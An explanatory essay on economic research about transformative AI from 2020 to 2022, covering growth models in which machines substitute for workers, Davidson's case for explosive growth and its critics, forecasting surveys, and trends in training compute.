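# The economics of transformative AI before ChatGPT, 2020–2022

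## Growth models with machines that can replace workers (October 2020)

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The idea goes back at least to 1960, when the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would soon replace all human labor. Most economic studies of AI have covered smaller, nearer-term effects, such as which industries will shed workers over the next few decades. Between October 2020 and the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a small group of economists and forecasters asked how fast the economy would grow, and what would happen to wages and jobs, if AI could do most human work.

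Several economists had already built models that bear on this, in different notations and for different purposes. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, put these models into one framework to show which assumptions led to which results. Philip Trammell worked at the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford University research centre that published the survey in October 2020, and Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia. They kept revising the survey, and a February 2023 version discusses work from 2021, so not everything in it was in the first version.

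### Workers as the bottleneck

Income per head in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. Over the same period, workers have received roughly two thirds of output as pay, and the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software) the remaining third. The economist Nicholas Kaldor described both regularities in 1957, and most growth models since then reproduce them by design. But growth was close to zero before the Industrial Revolution, and Trammell and Korinek see no good theoretical reason why it could not rise again.

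In the standard model, an economy produces output $Y$ from capital $K$ and labor $L$. Technology multiplies capital by $A$ and labor by $B$, so if $B$ doubles, each worker does the work of two. The effect of adding more machines depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\varepsilon$. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers, firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by $\varepsilon$%. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since nobody buys extra left shoes when they get cheaper. If the elasticity is infinite, buyers use only the cheaper input.

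When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the price of an input that becomes more plentiful falls so much that its owners receive a smaller share of total income. Food followed this pattern, and people now spend a much smaller share of their income on it than they did when it was scarce. The share rises if the elasticity is above 1, as it did for factory goods, which are a close substitute for handmade ones. People spent more of their income on factory goods as they became plentiful.

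With a constant elasticity, the production function is

$$Y = \left[(AK)^{\rho} + (BL)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\varepsilon - 1}{\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, then $\rho = -1$. When the workforce supplies 100 units of effective labor ($BL$) and there are 100 units of effective capital ($AK$), output is 50. Doubling the capital raises output to 67, and ten times the original capital raises it to 91, but no amount of capital can raise it above 100. The capital owners' share of output falls from a half to a third and then to 9%. Most estimates for whole economies put the elasticity below 1, which is why economists trace long-run growth of 2% to growth in $B$ (at rate $g_B$) rather than to the accumulation of machines.

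If AI only makes machines more productive (a higher $A$), long-run growth stays the same and the labor share rises toward 1, the opposite of what most people expect from automation. AI transforms the economy in this model only if it changes how well machines can substitute for workers.

### Machines in production

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, made that change directly by supposing that the elasticity rises above 1 and stays there. Machines can then drive growth even if workers do not become more productive. If the economy saves a fraction $s$ of its output, capital on its own can grow at the rate $sA$, where $A$ is now the annual output of a unit of capital. With a constant population, the long-run growth rate changes from the smaller of $sA$ and $g_B$ to the larger.

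Say that the economy saves 20% of output, that a unit of capital yields half a unit of output a year, and that $g_B$ is 2%. Capital could then grow by $0.2 \times 0.5 = 10\%$ a year. As long as workers are the bottleneck, the economy grows at 2% anyway. Once machines substitute for workers well enough, it grows at 10%. (Trammell and Korinek mostly leave out wear and tear. If 5% of the machines wore out each year, the new rate would be 5%, still more than double the old one.)

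That raises the growth rate only once. If $A$ also keeps rising, so does the growth rate. The same economy grows by 20% a year at $A = 1$ and by 40% at $A = 2$. Trammell and Korinek call growth that accelerates without limit a Type I growth explosion. In a Type II explosion, growth accelerates so fast that the model reaches infinite output at a finite date. Infinite output is physically impossible. They treat both types as paths that an economy might resemble for a while, until land or energy runs short.

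Nordhaus assumes the higher elasticity rather than deriving it from anything about AI, and everything else in his argument follows from it. He also looked for signs of the shift in economic data and on balance did not find them. Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, whose model the survey simplifies, asked who makes the robots. If making robots requires human workers, labor is still the bottleneck, so output rises to a higher ceiling and stops, and workers keep a positive share of income. Growth sustains itself only if robots can make robots, and the robot labor used to make them produces more robot labor than it uses up. AI that could do all office work would not meet this condition unless it also led to machines that could run mines, chip plants and assembly lines.

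In a few of the models, AI makes things worse. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff described an economy where the young save out of their wages and the old live off their savings. Better robots push wages down, so the young save less, and the next generation has less capital to work with. Output falls even though technology has improved. Trammell and Korinek doubt the effect would run in this direction, because people who live mainly off capital currently save more than people who live off wages. A shift of income toward capital owners should therefore raise both saving and growth.

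### Machines in research

So far $g_B$ has simply been given. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, researchers produce it:

$$g_B = \theta B^{\phi - 1}(SL)^{\lambda}.$$

Here $SL$ is the number of researchers and $\theta$ a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers add (it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work), and $\phi$ measures how existing technology affects the search for more. If $\phi$ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last, and a fixed number of researchers delivers slower and slower growth. Steady growth then requires a research workforce that itself grows, at some rate $g_L$:

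$$g_B = \frac{\lambda g_L}{1 - \phi}.$$

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, and the case for it is empirical. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) showed that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and they found the same tendency in nearly every area they studied. They estimate $\phi$ at −2.1. With $\lambda = 1$, a research workforce growing by 4% a year yields annual productivity growth of $4/3.1$, or about 1.3%. To get 2%, the number of researchers would have to grow by 6.2% a year, which cannot go on for long if the population grows slowly or not at all.

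The value of $\phi$ also determines the type of explosion. If $\phi$ is exactly 1, a growing research workforce produces a Type I explosion. If it is above 1, even a constant number of researchers produces a Type II explosion. If $\phi = 2$ and technology doubles in the first year, it doubles again in the next six months, then in the next three, and becomes infinite at the end of year two. Trammell and Korinek infer that $\phi$ has been below 1, because the number of researchers has long been growing while productivity growth has stayed level or declined.

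Machines could replace the researchers, and unlike people, machines multiply as output grows. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which do more research. Whether growth then speeds up or slows down depends on how hard ideas are to find. If machines do all the research but production still needs workers, doubling the level of technology doubles output and, in time, the number of machines available for research. But with $\phi = -2.1$, keeping the same growth rate after that doubling takes $2^{3.1}$, or about 8.6, times the research effort. Doubling the number of machines isn't nearly enough, so growth slows.

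Letting capital contribute to production as well makes the loop stronger. Trammell and Korinek sum up the combined effect in one number,

$$\gamma = \frac{\lambda}{(1 - a)(1 - \phi)},$$

where $a$ is capital's exponent in production: 1% more capital raises output by $a$%. (In the task-based model of Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, $a$ can stand for the fraction of tasks that machines do.) With the number of workers fixed, a $\gamma$ above 1 gives a Type II explosion and a $\gamma$ of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth. Below 1, output keeps rising but at an ever slower rate.

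Take $\phi = -2.1$ and $\lambda = 1$ again, and set $a$ to 1/3, capital's usual share of output. Then $\gamma$ is about 0.48. A 1% increase in capital raises output by 0.33% directly and by another 0.32% through research. The total, about 0.66%, is less than the original 1%, so each round of the loop is weaker than the one before. Even with machines doing all the research, $a$ would have to roughly double, to about 0.68, for each round to match the last. Automating research alone may therefore not be enough. If machines could replace everything in production except land, which receives 5% of output, $\gamma$ would be about 6.5.

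The 0.48 is a rough figure, because it depends on $\lambda$ and $\phi$ only through the ratio $\lambda/(1-\phi)$, here about 1/3, which comes from the record of human researchers. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), a later edition of the survey, Trammell and Korinek give reasons why machines might do better. As the research workforce grew, the ability of the average researcher probably fell, whereas an AI developer can run many copies of its best model. Correcting for that decline, Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate the ratio at 3/5, which would lower the break-even value of $a$ from 0.68 to 0.4. The ratio seems to be above 1 for AI software and may be around 5 for semiconductors. At values like these, research could set off an explosion while production still depended on workers.

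However, research may need information that only the wider economy generates, by making things and learning from the results. If so, extra virtual researchers would soon run out of useful work. The estimates differ by a factor of fifteen, and nobody has yet measured the ratio for research that machines do unaided.

Even at the pessimistic ratio of 1/3, growth could be fast for some time before it slowed. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling roughly every ten months. Such a burst of growth might last long enough for AI research to show how to automate production too.

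### Wages

A worker's wage equals output per worker times the labor share, so wages need not fall when the labor share collapses. If the elasticity is 2 and only machines improve, wages rise with the square root of output. A hundredfold increase in output then raises wages tenfold, while the labor share falls from 67% to about 7%. Wages rise because machines of this sort still complement people a little, and this effect becomes large when machines are extremely plentiful.

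If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, a worker earns what a machine would earn for the same work, and adding machines does not change the wage. Trammell and Korinek compare this to immigration by people with the same mix of skills as natives, which leaves wages unchanged once capital has grown in proportion to the population. If land is also scarce, wages fall, because each additional machine leaves less land for every unit of labor, human or mechanical. A unit of labor therefore adds less and less to output, and the wage can eventually fall to zero.

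Five of the roughly 25 scenarios that Trammell and Korinek tabulate show how much depends on such details.

| Scenario | Long-run growth | Labor share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines improve but remain poor substitutes for workers | Unchanged | Rises toward 1 | Somewhat higher |
| Machines are good but imperfect substitutes, and keep improving | Type I explosion | Falls to zero | Accelerate |
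| Machines are perfect substitutes, and keep improving | Type I explosion | Falls to zero | Settle at a low level |
| Same, with scarce land (elasticity of 1 between land and other inputs) | Higher, but steady | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |
| Perfect substitutes, with land that other inputs can hardly replace | Unchanged | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |

Robin Hanson had put numbers on a case close to the fourth row in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). He assigned 25% of output to labor, 50% to ordinary capital (including education) and 2% to computers. The rest goes to inputs that cannot be increased, which Trammell and Korinek interpret as land. He assumed that population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. While computers cost too much to do human jobs, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles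 every 16 years. Once they are cheap enough, computers, whose price keeps halving, take over labor's 25% share, and growth jumps to 45% a year, doubling the economy every 18 months. If people keep some jobs that only humans can do, accounting for 5% of output, doubling takes 27 months.

Hanson called these parameter values conservative, though the one for computer prices arguably is not, since it requires prices to keep halving at the same pace after computers make up more than a quarter of the economy. If prices halve every four years, Hanson's equation gives growth of about 25%, still many times any rate the world economy has sustained.

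Wages in this model fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years, and could drop below what a person needs to live. People as a group may still grow rich if they keep a constant fraction of the capital, but someone who owns only their own labor does not share in these gains. Hanson also cited a projection from historical growth rates that placed a jump of roughly this size around 2025. Trammell and Korinek, writing in 2025, saw no rise in the growth rate.

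### From a range of possibilities to a conclusion

Trammell and Korinek assign no probabilities or dates to their scenarios. They also treat all workers as alike, because they suppose that AI may outperform everyone in the long run regardless of skill, so they don't address which workers would lose first. They study where the economy ends up but not how it gets there. Their models assume that everyone has a job, which becomes implausible in the most alarming cases, where wages collapse and many people will not or cannot work. Trammell and Korinek suggest reading those cases as mass unemployment.

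Models of the transition came later. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years from 2026 to 2030 and includes displaced workers who have to look for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

The survey's conclusions have become firmer and narrower. Trammell and Korinek subtitled the original a guide to the "vast range of possibilities", and it included cases where AI slows growth. By October 2023, their abstract ended by judging that sufficiently advanced AI was "likely to deliver both effects", meaning faster growth and a lower labor share, and it described machines in research as speeding growth further. According to the abstract of the 2025 revision, fully automating production would "robustly" raise growth dramatically and lower the labor share,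 whereas automating research would hasten this but "may not produce it in isolation". Trammell and Korinek published the survey in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

Part of the new confidence about production comes from a calculation about natural resources. Their owners receive less than 5% of output, and that share is not clearly rising. If machines did everything else, capital's share would rise from 33% to 95%. In the survey's model with scarce land, this would multiply steady growth by about thirteen, for example from 2% to nearly 27%. Trammell and Korinek add that this can eventually happen without any improvement in robots. Once engineers know how to make a machine for every job, however expensive, wages only have to keep rising until people cost more than the machines.

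"Robustly" describes the step from full automation to fast growth, which does hold in most of the models. Nothing in the models indicates whether full automation is near.

The 2025 revision leaves the effect on wages, if anything, more uncertain than the original did. It adds a way for wages to fall even without a shortage of land. When robots improve, investors move capital out of the equipment that made workers productive and into more robots. But it also points out that Americans still spend a good deal on horses, a century after the car displaced them. Korinek expects people to keep paying for human childcare, sport and religious services after machines can do everything else. Trammell and Korinek think economic theory cannot predict how much people would pay.

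## Davidson's case for explosive growth and its critics (June 2021)

Trammell and Korinek attached no probabilities to their scenarios. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted probabilities because it was deciding how much weight to give to risks from advanced AI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, had drafted a forecast that gave transformative AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and about an 80% chance by 2100. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes gross world product (GWP, the world's total annual output) grow by 20–30% a year. If economists had good reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, that forecast could not be right.

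In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson (2021) asked whether they had such reasons. He defined explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate, and gave it a more than 10% chance of happening by 2100.

### Two readings of the past

Income per head in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. What Davidson calls the standard story extends that trend to 2100, with a little added for population growth and for poorer countries catching up. Over a longer period, however, growth has accelerated. Annual growth in gross world product first exceeded 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500, so a naive extrapolation puts 30% growth only decades away.

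David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, also at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of GWP that start in 10,000 BCE, when perhaps 4 million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each. In its simplest form, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, $y$:

$$\frac{\dot y}{y} = s\,y^{B}.$$

If $B$ were zero, growth would be steady. Roodman estimated $B$ at 0.55, which means that each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by about 46% and the next doubling takes 68% as long. GWP last doubled between 2000 and 2019. The next doubling would then take 13 years and the one after that 9, and infinitely many doublings would fit into the 41 years after 2019. The full model adds random shocks such as plagues and lucky inventions. Its median date for infinite output is 2047. Its median date for the first year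 of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

Roodman took this impossible result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it might speed up enormously (most plausibly because of AI) or collapse. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) also showed that the model predicts recent history poorly. When fitted only to the data before each date, it predicts too little growth for 1820, 1870 and 1913, and too much since 1990.

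Davidson did not trust the extrapolation by itself, and the failure of an older one helps to show why. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population and jokingly predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. For most of history, more output had meant more food and therefore more people, whose ideas raised output further. This feedback loop ended around 1880, when people in the richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose, so that more output led to higher incomes rather than more people.

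The timing fits, since growth at the frontier stopped accelerating soon afterwards. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, Davidson pointed out that semi-endogenous growth theory, in which ideas get harder to find, can explain both periods. Under this theory, growth can accelerate while higher output increases population, but it stops accelerating once that link is gone. Davidson assigned a probability of about 75% to this kind of explanation for the recent steady growth.

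The account of earlier history is less well supported. Its best evidence comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five isolated regions and found that their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in exactly the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. But five regions are a small sample, and Eurasia also started with better plants and animals for farming. Most papers on very long-run growth describe a single jump around the Industrial Revolution, and the errors Roodman's model makes for the nineteenth century support them. A single jump gives less reason to expect another, though it does not rule one out.

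### Labor that firms can build

An input is accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because firms reinvest part of their earnings in new ones. Labor was also accumulable until about 1880. If AI could do any job for less than a person costs, firms could spend output on more AI workers, and labor would become accumulable again.

Suppose the economy doubles its stock of machines and AI workers. A second set of factories with a second set of staff makes as much as the first, so output doubles. This requires no new inventions, because any number of factories can use the same design. But the extra AI workers also do research, and better technology raises output further. Doubling the inputs therefore more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns. That leaves proportionally more to reinvest, so growth accelerates.

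The growing difficulty of finding ideas weakens this loop. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI applied the estimate of this effect by Bloom, Jones and colleagues to an economy in which machines and AI do all the work. In that economy, 1% more machines and AI raises output by about 1% directly, compared with a third of a percent from machines when production still needs workers. The extra research they do adds another 0.32%, which brings the total above 1%, so each round of the loop is stronger than the last.

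Cheap AI workers might be enough for explosive growth even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that, if matching a human brain takes $10^{15}$ operations a second, the hardware and electricity for one AI worker would cost about $15,000 at the prices of the time. An economy that saved a fifth of its output could then grow by 30% a year. If it takes $10^{16}$ operations, also within the range of estimates, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Falling hardware prices would offset that tenfold increase in about eight years if they kept halving every two and a half years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

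### The odds

According to Davidson, explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks, in production, in research and in putting new technology to use. Davidson put the chance that such AI arrives early enough above 30%, and the chance that it then causes explosive growth above one third:

$$0.30 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.10.$$

Both inputs are judgment calls. The first is the chance of human-level AI or full automation by 2080, for which Davidson had three sources. In a survey, AI researchers gave about 30% or 60%, depending on the wording of the question. Cotra's draft gave 70%, and an earlier study by Davidson, based on historical analogies, gave 15%. The second input, one third, is Davidson's own estimate after weighing the objections, not the output of a model. Multiplying the two gives anything from 5% to 23%. So the report removed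 an objection to Cotra's 80% but did not come close to confirming it.

Economists did not expect explosive growth. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, experts expected income per head to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them were at least 90% sure that the average would stay below 5%. Davidson gave some reasons to discount these forecasts. The respondents rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10, saw growth rates only for the twentieth century, and were not asked about AI or unlikely outcomes. An average can also hide a late burst, since 75 years at 2% followed by five years at 30% comes to about 3.6% a year. Still, the survey gives no sign that the experts had such a burst in mind.

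Davidson expected growth to slow without advanced AI, because steady growth has needed ever more researchers and population growth is slowing. Theories that produce steady growth forever usually need a parameter to take an exact value, and Davidson found no convincing reason why it should. Davidson therefore considered stagnation highly plausible, and steady 2% growth for the rest of the century harder to defend than it looks.

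### Whether history is a guide to 30% growth

The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, thought 30% growth very unlikely. He first objected to comparing growth rates by their ratio. Growth has risen tenfold if it started at 0.3%, a hundredfold if it started at 0.03%, and infinitely if it started at zero. In each case it has risen by about three percentage points, and the historical record shows nothing like a rise of thirty.

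Davidson conceded that the ratio is a weak argument, but replied that someone in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to wrongly dismiss 3% growth. This reply justifies considering 30% growth, but gives no positive reason to expect it.

Jones also asked what 30% annual growth would look like. Over 25 years it would multiply income by about 700 ($1.3^{25}$), which Jones rounded to a thousand. American income today is about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation. To multiply it by a thousand, people would have to replace most existing equipment, as they once replaced stables with airports. The owners of the old equipment would fight to preserve its value.

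Davidson answered that much of the rise could come from spreading what already exists. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, and some people consume $1 million a year. Bringing everyone up to that level would be a hundredfold increase, which takes about 18 years at 30% growth. Jones called this a different problem. Poor countries mostly stay poor because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and Jones saw no account of how AI would fix those. The two were somewhat closer by the end of the exchange, when Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it and Davidson agreed that longer spells are less likely.

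### Bottlenecks

Jones put most weight on bottlenecks. As some goods become cheap, spending shifts toward things people haven't learned to do much better. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester, yet farming has fallen from about half of American GDP to a couple of percent because food became cheap. Mending a broken limb and getting across town have improved much less. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but they would not make the trip any faster.

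Benjamin Jones, Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones formalized this idea in a task-based model. Output depends on many tasks, and if the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Automating a fixed set of tasks then raises growth only for a while. Growth stays high only if automation keeps spreading to new tasks or eventually covers all of them.

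Suppose AI makes output unlimited in all tasks except a fraction $f$. Let $\rho$ again stand for $(\varepsilon - 1)/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If no workers enter or leave the remaining tasks, total output rises by a factor of $f^{1/\rho}$. If the displaced workers move into those tasks, it rises by a factor of $f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$.

| Elasticity between tasks | Half of tasks automated, nobody moves | Half automated, workers move | 90% automated, workers move |
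|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 4 times | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1/2 | 2 times | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1/3 | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 32 times |

Jones told Davidson that unlimited productivity in half of all tasks would raise income per head by only 50%. Davidson, using an elasticity of 2/3, got a fourfold increase. Jones did not state an elasticity, but the first formula gives 50% at about 0.37. A modest difference in the elasticity, which economists cannot measure well, can therefore greatly change the projected rise in income.

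Erdil and Besiroglu relied on the case in which output rises a hundredfold and people still do 10% of tasks. That rise means growth of about 30% a year if it takes 18 years, but less than 10% a year if it takes 50. Assuming that AI's output is unlimited also inflates the result. If AI did only nine times as much work on each task as people do now, full automation could raise output at most tenfold.

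More recent work is closer to Jones's view. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) assume an elasticity below 1/2. In the table, lowering the elasticity from 1/2 to 1/3 removes two thirds of the gain from automating 90% of tasks. Korinek and colleagues use 1/2 in their 2026 scenarios but note that some published estimates are above 1, where such bottlenecks disappear.

Davidson accepted that a few tasks might hold back the whole economy, and put the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than 50%. He thought that once AI had exhausted one kind of work, it might move to another that people still valued, such as research into extending life. Jones also expected doctors, lawyers and unions to block AI that threatened their jobs. Davidson replied that if a single region allowed AI, it would grow so fast that others would copy it or become insignificant.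 Erdil and Besiroglu also thought regulation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and cited Britain's failure to stop its industrial machinery from being smuggled abroad. But Britain was trying to keep a technology from other countries, while the doctors Jones described would only have to keep AI out of their own hospitals.

### An AI economy that GDP misses

Anton Korinek reviewed a draft of Davidson's report in *Comments on GWP Growth* and asked what exactly would be growing. GDP counts the goods people consume and the equipment firms invest in. A data center counts as investment, but most of the energy and maintenance an AI system uses counts only as a cost of making something else.

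Korinek imagined two trading islands. People on one sell oil to AIs on the other and buy services in return. The AI economy nearly doubles every year. The humans benefit from the services, but these are a small part of what they buy, and their energy costs rise each year because the AIs buy energy too. Human GDP grows modestly or might even fall. Korinek thought an AI takeoff alongside a stagnant human economy was one of the central scenarios. Davidson accepted the distinction between the two economies and thought growth could stay at 30% a year for longer if AIs' consumption was counted than in the human economy alone.

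This makes GWP a weaker test of whether AI is transformative, because official growth figures could stay low even if it were. But Davidson's forecast is about measured GWP, so Korinek's scenario would count against it.

### Forecasts and scenarios since 2022

Superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, were far more doubtful than Davidson. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated long-term risks. One question was whether world GDP would, in any year by 2100, exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that the median superforecaster gave this a 2.75% chance and the median expert 19%. In a post-tournament survey that overlapped with the release of ChatGPT, the figures were 3% and 10%.

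The superforecasters gave growth above 15% much less than a 10% chance, even though that threshold was half of Davidson's 30%. Their median chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare artificial general intelligence achieved by 2100 was 75%. Together, the two medians imply a chance of at most about 4% that such AI leads to growth above 15%, while Davidson put the chance of growth above 30% at more than one third. The superforecasters' later record does not settle who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well.

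In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. Economists' views have shifted much less. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median forecast for annual US growth was 2.5% in every group. The economists expected growth of only 3.5% even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

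Korinek and colleagues (who include Charles Jones) offer scenarios for the United States in 2030, without probabilities.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected by AI | 0 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor share | 60% | 59% | 56% | 45% |

Even the extreme scenario, in which AI affects office and professional work but not physical work, reaches only about half of Davidson's threshold. Faster research contributes almost nothing, raising the stock of ideas by 0.6% by 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back and because better ideas do not lead to further automation in this model. Korinek and colleagues describe this as probably a lower bound. A 2026 model by Korinek, Davidson and two other economists includes more of the feedback from ideas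 to automation, and in that model research can set off explosive growth.

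## Fast growth in computing power, slow growth in productivity (2021–2022)

By 2022, the data available for judging these forecasts seemed to conflict. The computing power used to train a leading AI model was growing about fourfold a year, but US productivity (output per hour worked) had grown by only 1.3% a year from 2006 to 2019, less than half the rate of the decade before.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, had already pointed to the contrast between astonishing new technologies and disappointing productivity statistics. The economist Robert Solow made a similar complaint in 1987, when he joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity figures.

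### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated it for 123 systems dating from 1952 to 2022. Members of the team founded Epoch AI later in 2022. Each system had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. Papers from 2020 onward had had little time to collect citations, so the team selected those by judgment.

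Developers often did not publish their training compute. If a paper described the model in enough detail, the team counted the operations directly. Otherwise they estimated the total from the hardware and the training time. For example, a thousand chips that can each perform $10^{14}$ operations a second, running at 30% of capacity for 30 days, carry out about $8 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Sometimes the team had to guess which chip the developers had used. They expected most estimates to be right to within a factor of two, which matters little for a trend that spans nearly twenty powers of ten. The estimates cover only the final training run, not earlier experiments.

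| Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All, 1952–2010 | About 20 months | 1.5 times |
| All, 2010–2022 | About 6 months | 4 times |
| Very large models, late 2015–2022 | About 10 months | 2.3 times |
| OpenAI's 2018 estimate, for 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |

The rate before 2010 roughly matches Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double every two years. The very large models began with AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2015 Go-playing program, and they used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as models on the ordinary trend.

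OpenAI's much faster estimate came from only 15 systems. Sevilla and colleagues think it combined ordinary models from the early years with very large ones from the later years, so a jump in a few companies' budgets looked like a faster trend. Growth after 2017 supports their explanation. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, whereas on OpenAI's trend it would have used more than a thousand times as much. But the team was not confident that the very large models form a separate group. The 10-month figure is based on fewer than 20 of them, and the slower growth might have been noise.

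Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a web summary of the paper, puts the total growth in compute since 2010 at 10 billion-fold, which would require doubling every 4.3 months. But in the paper itself, the trend line for all models rises from $10^{15}$ operations in 2010 to $6 \times 10^{22}$ in 2022, a factor of 60 million. Doubling every 5.6 months for 12 years gives a similar factor, about 55 million. Even comparing an ordinary model from 2010 with the largest of 2022 gives a factor of only about a billion.

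Epoch AI later estimated that the training compute of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 4–5 a year, doubling every five to six months. So the leading developers did not follow the slower trend of 2.3 times a year. Over four years, compute grows 28-fold at the slower rate and about 400-fold at 4.5 times a year.

### What the computing power cost

Most of this growth in compute came from developers spending more, and cheaper chips explain only a small part of it. The computing speed that a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years, or risen by roughly 30% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) combined that figure with the compute data and found that the cost of a final training run roughly tripled each year between 2009 and 2022, though it rose by only about 60% a year for the very large models.

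Spending on training runs cannot triple every year for long. The most expensive run in the data was for Minerva, a Google model that solved mathematics problems, and used about $3.3 million worth of chip time. If that cost tripled every year, a single run would cost 1% of American GDP by 2032. Epoch AI expected spending to grow more slowly and reach that level around 2040, its best guess in a range from 2033 to 2062.

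The same numbers help explain the puzzle of 2022. Minerva's $3.3 million training cost was about one seven-millionth of American GDP. Training compute had grown very fast, but from almost nothing, so nobody should have expected to see it in national statistics. AI could raise productivity only once many firms used it, and the compute data don't measure how many did.

### Computing power in research

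Computing power affects growth more directly through research. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) asked what would happen if scientists in every field relied on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Research has mostly depended on people, and American universities spend only about 6% of their science and engineering research budgets on equipment and software.

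The team collected 151 computer-vision models from 2012 to 2021 and estimated how much the models' performance depended on compute and how much on the skill of the researchers who built them. To measure skill, they trained a neural network on those researchers' publication records. They concluded that a competitive firm doing research with deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research is now.

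They then put this result into a version of Charles Jones's model in which research also uses capital. With $n$ for population growth, and $\lambda$ and $\phi$ as before, long-run growth in technology is

$$g = \frac{\beta + \lambda}{1 - \beta - \phi}\, n.$$

The new exponent $\beta$ measures how much research increases when capital does. If it is zero, the formula reduces to Jones's. A higher $\beta$ raises growth by strengthening the feedback loop between output, machines and ideas.

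With the team's illustrative values of $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\phi = 0.5$, raising capital's share of research spending, $\beta/(\beta+\lambda)$, from 6% to 30% means raising $\beta$ from about 0.025 to 0.17. Growth then nearly doubles, from 0.89 to 1.73 times the rate of population growth. The team itself estimates that productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the past 70 years.

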